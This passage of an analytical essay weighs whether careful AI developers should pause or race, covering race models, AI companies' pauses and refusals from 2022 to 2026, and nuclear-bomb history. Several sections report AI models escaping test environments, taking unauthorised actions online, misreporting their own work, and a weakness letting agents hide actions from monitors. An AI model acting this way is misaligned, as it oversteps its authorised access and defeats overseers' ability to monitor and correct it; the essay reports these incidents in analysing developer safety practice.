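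They suggest that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes warnings from experts, the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a poll of voters does not measure what risks a government will take. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

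Fear of disaster does not always give developers a reason to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. That harm cancels out when a player compares building first with letting a rival build first, so a worse catastrophe gives the player no extra reason to wait. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because in their model, a country that pauses and wins prevents a disaster that its rival might have caused.

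### When some players deny the risk

The models in which fear leads to restraint depend on the players agreeing about the danger. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know the exact chance of disaster, Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed, and Roussel and colleagues assume that disaster would harm both countries equally and leave differing beliefs for later work. Karnofsky would reject the premise of agreement, because he thinks too few developers want to slow down for this to be a coordination problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

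A government that denies the risk believes the payoffs are those in the advocates' matrix, where racing is always better. Its rival may believe they are those in the last of the four versions, and so prefer a mutual pause. With those payoffs, the worried government would stop if the other shared its fears, but it should race against one that denies the risk. Inspectors could only confirm to the worried government that the other was racing.

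The result of *Racing to the Precipice* also changes when one of the two teams thinks disaster is impossible, again with e = 1, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. That team drops every precaution because it sees no danger in doing so, and if it wins, disaster is certain. The worried team can never win with complete safety, and does best with a safety level of one third, lower than the one half it would choose against an equally worried rival. It then wins 22 per cent of the time, and the total risk is 93 per cent. Joining lowers the risk by seven points from certain disaster, but only because the careful team also becomes fairly reckless.

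The moratorium model leads to different advice. Suppose two equally capable countries compete, with σ at 0.1, and one races because it denies the risk. If the worried country drops out, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If it races too, the chance is still 15 per cent, because it is just as dangerous as its rival. The risk falls, to about 12 per cent, only if the worried country keeps developing AI but refuses to cut corners, in which case it wins 18 per cent of the time.

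The two models give different results because complete safety slows a company a great deal in the first and much less in the second. When safety causes little delay, a company can stay careful and still have a chance against a reckless rival. This makes Karnofsky's search for safety measures that cause little delay valuable even if the rival never copies them. If the delay is large, the company must either become reckless or lose. Both models leave out the danger from speeding up the race, which would count against joining.

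Developers who accept that a disaster is possible can also cause one. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several well-meaning actors decides what happens to everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 65 per cent. With nine developers it would be 61 per cent, so even a careful newcomer adds to the risk if it is as likely as the others to be wrong.

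## What happened when AI companies held back or set an example

Anyone modeling an AI race has to assume how quickly a rival will do what a careful company declines to do, and whether the rival will copy any of that company's caution. AI companies have held back several times since 2022, which provides some evidence on both points. The evidence is weak because nobody can observe what would have happened if those companies had gone ahead.

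### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He kept it in internal testing because he feared that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *TIME*, that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic released the chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, according to NDTV.

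Anthropic held back a product, and a rival launched a similar one within months. Few episodes support so directly the premise that someone will build it anyway. But Anthropic kept the model and went on to train better ones, so the episode does not show what would happen if a careful company stopped building.

Anthropic may have hastened ChatGPT's release without releasing anything itself. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried their chatbot out after hearing that Anthropic was working on one. If the report is right, a company can speed up its rivals just by building a powerful system, because they react to what they think it has.

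Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Claude might have started the same frenzy in the summer, which would mean that Amodei delayed the race by about three months. But a little-known start-up's chatbot might have attracted far less attention than OpenAI's did, and then holding it back did not delay the race. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that "it's not totally clear-cut". Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision "very commercially expensive" in February 2026.

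Amodei has compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, which Karnofsky thinks is the wrong model for AI. The 2022 episode doesn't show which of them is right. As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic never offered to hold Claude back if OpenAI held back its own chatbot, so OpenAI never had to choose between racing and a mutual delay.

Anthropic stayed at the frontier after holding back. Many people who worried about AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety above money, and Perrigo found that this reputation had mostly lasted. By early 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, and in March it released a model that was by some measures the best available to the public. This weakens the worry that a careful company that pauses will fall behind for good, although catching up was easier in 2022, when frontier models were much cheaper to train.

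### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic risked losing the US Defense Department as a customer by refusing, on principle, to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department already used Anthropic's models on classified networks and wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions.

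Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had already accepted the department's terms. Anthropic was harder to replace than these alternatives suggest, since Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the company's models.

A seller who refuses can affect what the next seller is willing to supply, even if the buyer still gets its goods. Anthropic's refusal may have affected OpenAI's terms in this way. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same two prohibitions. Critics answered that it relied on existing law and left the military more room, and OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, which fits Glover's argument that one refusal can make the next one easier. However, OpenAI might have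 asked for similar limits anyway.

The dispute was about how a customer could use existing models. Anthropic did not slow its research, and OpenAI did not build anything it wouldn't have built anyway. So the episode provides good evidence about how fast a government can find another supplier, but little about whether someone else would build a more dangerous model if one developer refrained.

### The pauses of 2026

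Both companies also held back models or training in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos, its model with unusual hacking skills, between February and June, and Amodei has said that the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes the remark. The other cases came between July and the end of the year.

| Who held back | What | For how long | Releases during or after |
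|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April |
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol |
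| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released new models in mid-November |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's largest planned run was still on hold and that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading company to reveal that it had paused some training (Nolan, 2026). It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized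 actions* (2026).

The AI frontier looked quiet for a few weeks that August. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the period to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently learned that their models had broken into outside systems, and both had repairs to make. That explains the timing of their pauses even if neither followed the other's example. Anthropic spoke second, so it may have copied OpenAI's openness about pausing, but neither company asked the other to stop or promised to stay paused until the other was ready.

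In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

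Two days into that pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it must have trained beforehand. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol while its own training was still on hold. Since companies release models well after they start training them, releases during a pause are weak evidence about whether anyone sped up or slowed down in response. Any effect would appear later and would be hard to separate from everything else that changed.

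OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a safety failing rather than a lack of ability. According to the Chinese report *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised limits and on telling users clearly what it had done. This is evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes hold back its best product. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it could still sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a new model that was nearly as good at coding and using computers and cost a fifth as much. About seven weeks after the shelving became public, OpenAI also had a new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among the new flagships that all three big American companies released within ten days.

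There is little sign that these pauses slowed the industry's output. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally by the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, out of 44 for the year so far. The companies averaged about two a week from 7 October, up from fewer than one a week before then. Small, cheap models count the same as flagships, so the tally measures how busy the companies were, not how fast AI was improving.

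Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the clearest case of restraint, since no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

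Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. But the blog concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

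Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it made headlines, although some of the rise could have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock at that day's close. If a six-week delay harms a company so little, companies can be more cautious without losing to competitors than executives often suggest. Investors might react very differently to a six-month delay, and it is too early to know whether any rival will follow Anthropic's example.

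### How much time one exit can buy

A company that leaves the race can delay the frontier only by about the length of its lead, unless its exit changes how fast the others move. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is three months ahead of the next company and both advance at the same speed. If the leader quits, the frontier stands still for three months until the second company reaches the leader's old position. After that, the frontier advances at the same speed as before but stays three months behind where it would have been. If the second company quit instead, there would be no delay.

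Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Their order changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November the top place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited scorecard, passed from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week. A tiny difference in scores can change which model is first, so the switch is better evidence that the leaders are close than of how far apart they are.

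Open-weight models also limit what a company can achieve by exiting, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and an average can hide longer gaps in particular skills. But if the lag is still close to three months, a capability that a careful company withholds may soon be available to people whom no company supervises.

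These short lags do not prove that an exit achieves little, since followers may be close behind only because they have someone to follow. They can train on a leader's outputs, skip experiments it has shown to be dead ends, and raise money from investors who want them to catch up. Suppose the second company is three months behind when the leader exits, and without a leader it advances at only three-quarters of its usual speed. It would need four months, not three, to reach the point where the leader stopped. After a year it would be six months behind where the leader would have been if it had continued, and the gap would still be growing.

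The leader's exit could also speed up the follower. If the leader's former staff joined the follower and made it 10% faster, the delay after a year would be less than two months and would soon disappear. Karnofsky's case against withdrawing therefore depends heavily on his guess about where Anthropic's employees would go.

The top AI companies probably depend less on a leader than they did in 2022. According to Hao, Google's leaders committed to giant models only after ChatGPT alarmed them, which suggests that the leader then supplied much of the motive. By late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had two strong rivals to chase and the money to do it. If one of them stopped, the other two would still be competing with each other. Companies further back may still depend heavily on a leader, especially any that train their models on American ones, but they would have one to follow unless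 all of the American leaders stopped.

### Whether safety policies spread

Anthropic's best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety policies. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, partly in the hope that competitors would feel pressure to do the same. Its two main competitors later did so, OpenAI with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with a similar framework in May 2024.

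But governments were pressing for the same thing. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before a third summit in Paris.

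The timing of other companies' policies partly fits both imitation of Anthropic and pressure from governments. If companies were copying Anthropic to compete for staff, its closest competitors should have moved first, whatever governments were doing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic for the same researchers, were among the first. If companies were responding to governments, their policies should cluster around the summits. OpenAI did announce its preparedness team just before the Bletchley summit, Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit in February 2025.

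The two explanations may also work together. An official can more easily ask every company for a safety policy when one company has already shown what such a policy looks like. California went further in September 2025 with a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. If Anthropic's example helped make that law possible, it influenced even companies that did not care what researchers thought of them.

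Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the person to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said so. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice. Rivals would then be copying something that matters less to recruits than it seems. The account also comes from Amodei himself, who does not name the practices or the companies.

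Companies find it easier to copy a policy than to keep to it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo in 2024 that such policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Within two years Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Other companies can copy that decision too, as Williams and Freund feared they might.

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a clearer case of one company following another's example than the spread of policies is. Altman made the promise within days of Amodei's, and no American law required either commitment. But the Hugging Face incident had put OpenAI under heavy pressure to let outsiders in, so it might have offered something similar without Anthropic's example.

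Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carry out a pilot review of its internal systems. The Straits Times reported that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review is better evidence of openness than a promise, but if it took place before September, Anthropic's commitment can't have caused it.

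Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April and sells Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. It did not need to learn the idea of restricting releases from Anthropic, because it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of misuse.

### Whether careful companies stay careful

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligence, over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on this, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything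 close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

The promise was more modest than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company soon had far more. If the reports are right, OpenAI failed to keep the promise even though doing so would have required a smaller share of its computing power each year.

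OpenAI gave a similar figure in August 2026, when it estimated that its new monitoring systems used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitored. This does not fulfil the old promise, which was for alignment research. Monitoring can catch a misbehaving model without making the next one safer. But it takes a substantial amount of computing power on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI accepted that within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The accident seems to have done more than the public promise to make the company devote computing power to safety.

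The accidents of 2026 also involved Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for care. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside contractor set up the test environment wrongly and let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for all these tests, so the results are not evidence of how its public products behave.

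They are evidence about how well Anthropic understands its own models. In a later post, the company admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this kind of behaviour, but it calls the field "unsettled science". A developer can be sincere and still not be careful enough, because being careful includes knowing what could go wrong.

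OpenAI's record looks worse, but the two companies are hard to compare. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it found these cases through a broad review of past activity, and a company that searches harder will find more. One of its models also reached the internet in September, after the company had spent the summer strengthening its defences. The two companies run different numbers of tests with different models. A fair comparison would need the same auditors to examine both, which embedded evaluators might one day do.

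Both companies responded with practical changes. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, before its models' break-ins became public, according to Gizmodo. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected its training systems to the outside. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. These findings are a credit to the people who searched, but they also suggest how insecure both companies were while building some of the world's most powerful models.

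OpenAI's rule on internet access could become a useful test of whether good practices also spread from OpenAI to its competitors. The rule is specific and probably inconvenient, and OpenAI adopted it without waiting for other companies. If Anthropic and Google adopt it too, that would suggest that good practices can spread from any leading company, including one that critics consider less careful. That would slightly weaken the case for having Anthropic in particular at the frontier.

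The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for which outside experts grade AI companies, gives a rough idea of how far apart the companies are on safety. In July 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI got a D and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, failed. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and every other company was in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control.

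The experts rely heavily on what companies publish and on their answers to a survey, so a company that discloses more may get a higher grade than an equally careful one that discloses less. The grades also predate the incidents of 2026. With those caveats, Anthropic's grade is well above those of Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, but barely above those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those two are the companies most likely to lead if Anthropic does not, so the relevant gap in safety is probably much smaller than a comparison with the most careless developer would suggest.

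## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The American decisions to pursue the atomic and hydrogen bombs are easier to judge than the decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic to enter the AI race, because historians have read the German research reports, the advice that American leaders received and part of the Soviet record. Nobody can yet say what would have happened if either company had stayed out. Both bomb decisions depended on the worse-actor argument. In 1939 physicists urged the United States to investigate an atomic bomb because Germany might build one. In 1950 President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb because the Soviet Union might build one.

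### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, tried restraint first. Early in 1939, experiments suggested that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction. Szilard asked physicists in other countries to keep such results out of the journals, where German scientists would read them. His plan could work only if everyone agreed, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway in April. That same month, German officials convened a group of scientists to study the new source of energy.

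In the summer of 1939, Szilárd turned to Albert Einstein, and together they wrote to President Roosevelt. Their letter of 2 August appears in full in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein called a uranium bomb conceivable but far from certain. He asked Roosevelt to secure a supply of uranium, speed up research and stay in touch with the physicists, but not to build a bomb. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments.

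Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, was thinking along the same lines. By his account, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he worked out the idea of nuclear deterrence that summer. He reasoned that Hitler would not dare to use the bomb if Britain and its allies also had it. He later decided this was a fallacy, because deterrence might have worked only with a rational leader. Before the war began, he consulted his old supervisor in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, who said he would never do such work himself but would not tell Rotblat what to do. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and that overcame Rotblat's scruples, according to Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*.

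Many scientists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. They had some grounds, since German chemists had been the first to split uranium. But the fear also grew without new evidence. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence reports from Germany and assumed that its physicists had kept up with his own. His conclusion supported the faster programme he already wanted.

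### What Germany was doing

By then, Germany had decided not to make the effort. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. The army wanted weapons that would be ready in time for the war, so in early 1942 it handed its uranium research back to a civilian council. The scientists never properly worked out how a bomb would function. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on the research, or about $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, cost $2 billion.

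Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, but both sides accept that the Nazi state never attempted the huge industrial effort that a bomb required.

When Einstein wrote his letter in 1939, physicists could still reasonably believe that someone would build the bomb anyway, although Germany never did. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940.

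The Allies learned only slowly that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, read German journals in the first years of the war and found no sign that a large project was occupying the country's scientists. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite doubt remained. In February the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. That November a scientific mission following the Allied armies concluded from captured papers that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of getting one soon.

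Groves's rule was to assume that Germany was making an all-out effort until he had "positive knowledge to the contrary", as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him. This was defensible in wartime because underestimating Hitler could have been disastrous. But evidence that a rival is not building something tends to arrive late and incomplete, so a builder who insists on certainty will continue long after the threat has become improbable.

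The American effort did not provoke Germany to speed up, because German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the effort was. The danger the project added came from the use of the bomb against Japan, which had no atomic weapons, and from a new arms race with the Soviet Union.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

In March 1944 Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked. He had also begun to doubt that Germany would build a bomb first, since the Americans needed so much time. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut, according to the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned towards the end of the year that Germany had given up on building a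 bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

No other scientist is known to have left Los Alamos for this reason. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its use after that. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat described all three groups as scientists with a social conscience, and said that most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide what to do with the bomb.

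Saving lives in the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it had to be defended separately, because a physicist's original reason for joining, to deter Hitler, did not justify bombing Japanese cities. The project had also grown too large to stop easily. Its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and Popp and colleagues write that by then its cost and momentum ruled out stopping.

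As far as anyone can tell, Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, which the Americans first tested less than seven months later. It also could not influence his colleagues. Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He did not publish his full explanation for 40 years, whereas news of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached millions of people within days. Rotblat's case is therefore good evidence that a large project can replace one scientist, but we can learn little from it about what a public refusal can achieve.

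Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, because people tend to abandon their moral principles once a war begins. Einstein was more definite, saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger".

### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, a month after Germany's surrender, Szilard and six other scientists at the Chicago laboratory sent Washington their advice on the bomb's use. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) recalled that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so quickly. They argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because this would start an arms race and make other countries less willing to trust an American offer to control the weapon.

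Franck and colleagues thought the United States could not stay ahead for long by keeping secrets or buying up uranium. Other countries might catch up in three or four years. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, since an enemy that feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first. They believed that every major power wanted to avoid nuclear war and that only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. Game theorists would now call this an assurance game. Franck and colleagues did not expect trust to be enough by itself, so they wanted inspectors to ration uranium ore or track every pound mined.

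If an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible, the Franck Report recommended that the United States demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in the desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, it warned that even a demonstration might be a mistake. It predicted that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, so a country that expected a race should delay its start and use the time to extend its lead. The report acknowledged that Congress might refuse to fund further work on a weapon it had never seen, and that the United States could then lose its lead while it waited.

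That argument is useful because it supports restraint even granting the worse-actor premise that others will build the technology. A country may build the weapon in case of need but avoid giving its rivals proof that it works.

A panel of scientists advising the government replied that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Chicago scientists also failed to persuade Stimson and his advisers (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Stalin ordered an urgent Soviet bomb programme within two weeks of Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb in August 1949, almost exactly when Franck and colleagues had expected. But he had spies inside the Manhattan Project and had already started a smaller programme, so a demonstration on an island might have slowed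 him only a little.

The episode is strong evidence against the assumption that careful builders stay careful. The scientists who worried most about the bomb had helped create it, but they had no power over how their government used it.

### Two ways to refuse the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived an older American idea, the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In this weapon, an atomic bomb heats and compresses a heavy form of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. The fuel is cheap and designers can keep adding more, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. The US government asked its senior scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

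The General Advisory Committee (1949), under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. In the same document they recommended more work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield, as they did not want the United States to disarm. They gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, but they thought it was useful mainly for killing civilians on a vast scale. They disagreed about what the United States should promise.

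Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and thought that building an American one would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six saw a chance to set limits on war "by example", and thought humanity would be better off if nobody demonstrated that such a bomb was possible.

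Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong to start developing the hydrogen bomb, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build it. Their version was conditional on the Soviet response. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country that cheated would have to test its bomb before it could be confident in the design, and the United States would very probably detect the test. In the meantime, American atomic bombs would protect against a surprise.

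They also called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which may seem to imply that Soviet refusal could not make building it right. Their position can still be consistent, because they objected specifically to initiating a programme, and a person can think that starting a terrible competition is worse than joining one. They did not say what the United States should do if the Soviets rejected the pledge.

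### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already called for a "quantum jump" on 5 October and wanted an intensive effort to get ahead, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The physicist Edward Teller had argued since 1945 that the hydrogen bomb was inevitable if it was possible at all, and told Fermi that people could at most delay it by some years. He thought building it was compatible with international control, which would be on a firmer basis once the full danger was known.

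The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They feared that others would see a public renunciation as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons. Supporters of the bomb went further and warned that restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

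On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. By a well-known account, he asked his advisers at their final meeting whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. But the worse-actor argument also depends on whether the Russians would have built it if the United States had held back. Truman decided without testing this, since no one in his government put the proposed pledge to Stalin. The government kept the debate secret until the end, so the public had no part in it.

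The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. The Soviets first tested a comparable design three years later, on 22 November 1955, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out. People often put the gap at only ten months because the Soviets tested Andrei Sakharov's "Layer Cake" on 12 August 1953, but that device was a large atomic bomb that got part of its energy from fusion.

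The Americans built their weapon first but did not fully understand it. They expected their test of 1 March 1954 to release the energy of four to six million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of about fourteen million, according to *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the time. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### Whether the United States could have waited

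Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He gave his answer in a 1975 Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and in *The Advisors* (1976). The article's summary calls the committee's opposition "basically correct".

York thought the Soviets would most probably have taken much longer to build a full hydrogen bomb if the United States had held back. He also worked out the worst plausible case, in which American restraint had no effect on them. In that case, the United States would have begun a major programme after detecting the Layer Cake test.

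| Event | What happened | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| United States commits itself to a hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | August 1953 |
| Soviet Layer Cake test | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First full Soviet hydrogen bomb test | November 1955 | November 1955 |
| First full American hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | April 1956 or earlier |

Even at their actual pace, the Americans would have been about five months behind the Soviets. York expected them to work faster, because the programme would have had broader support and better technology. They would also have kept improving their atomic bombs, the largest of which released half a megaton in 1952. A single Soviet test would not have given Moscow a usable arsenal immediately, and the United States would still have had far more atomic weapons.

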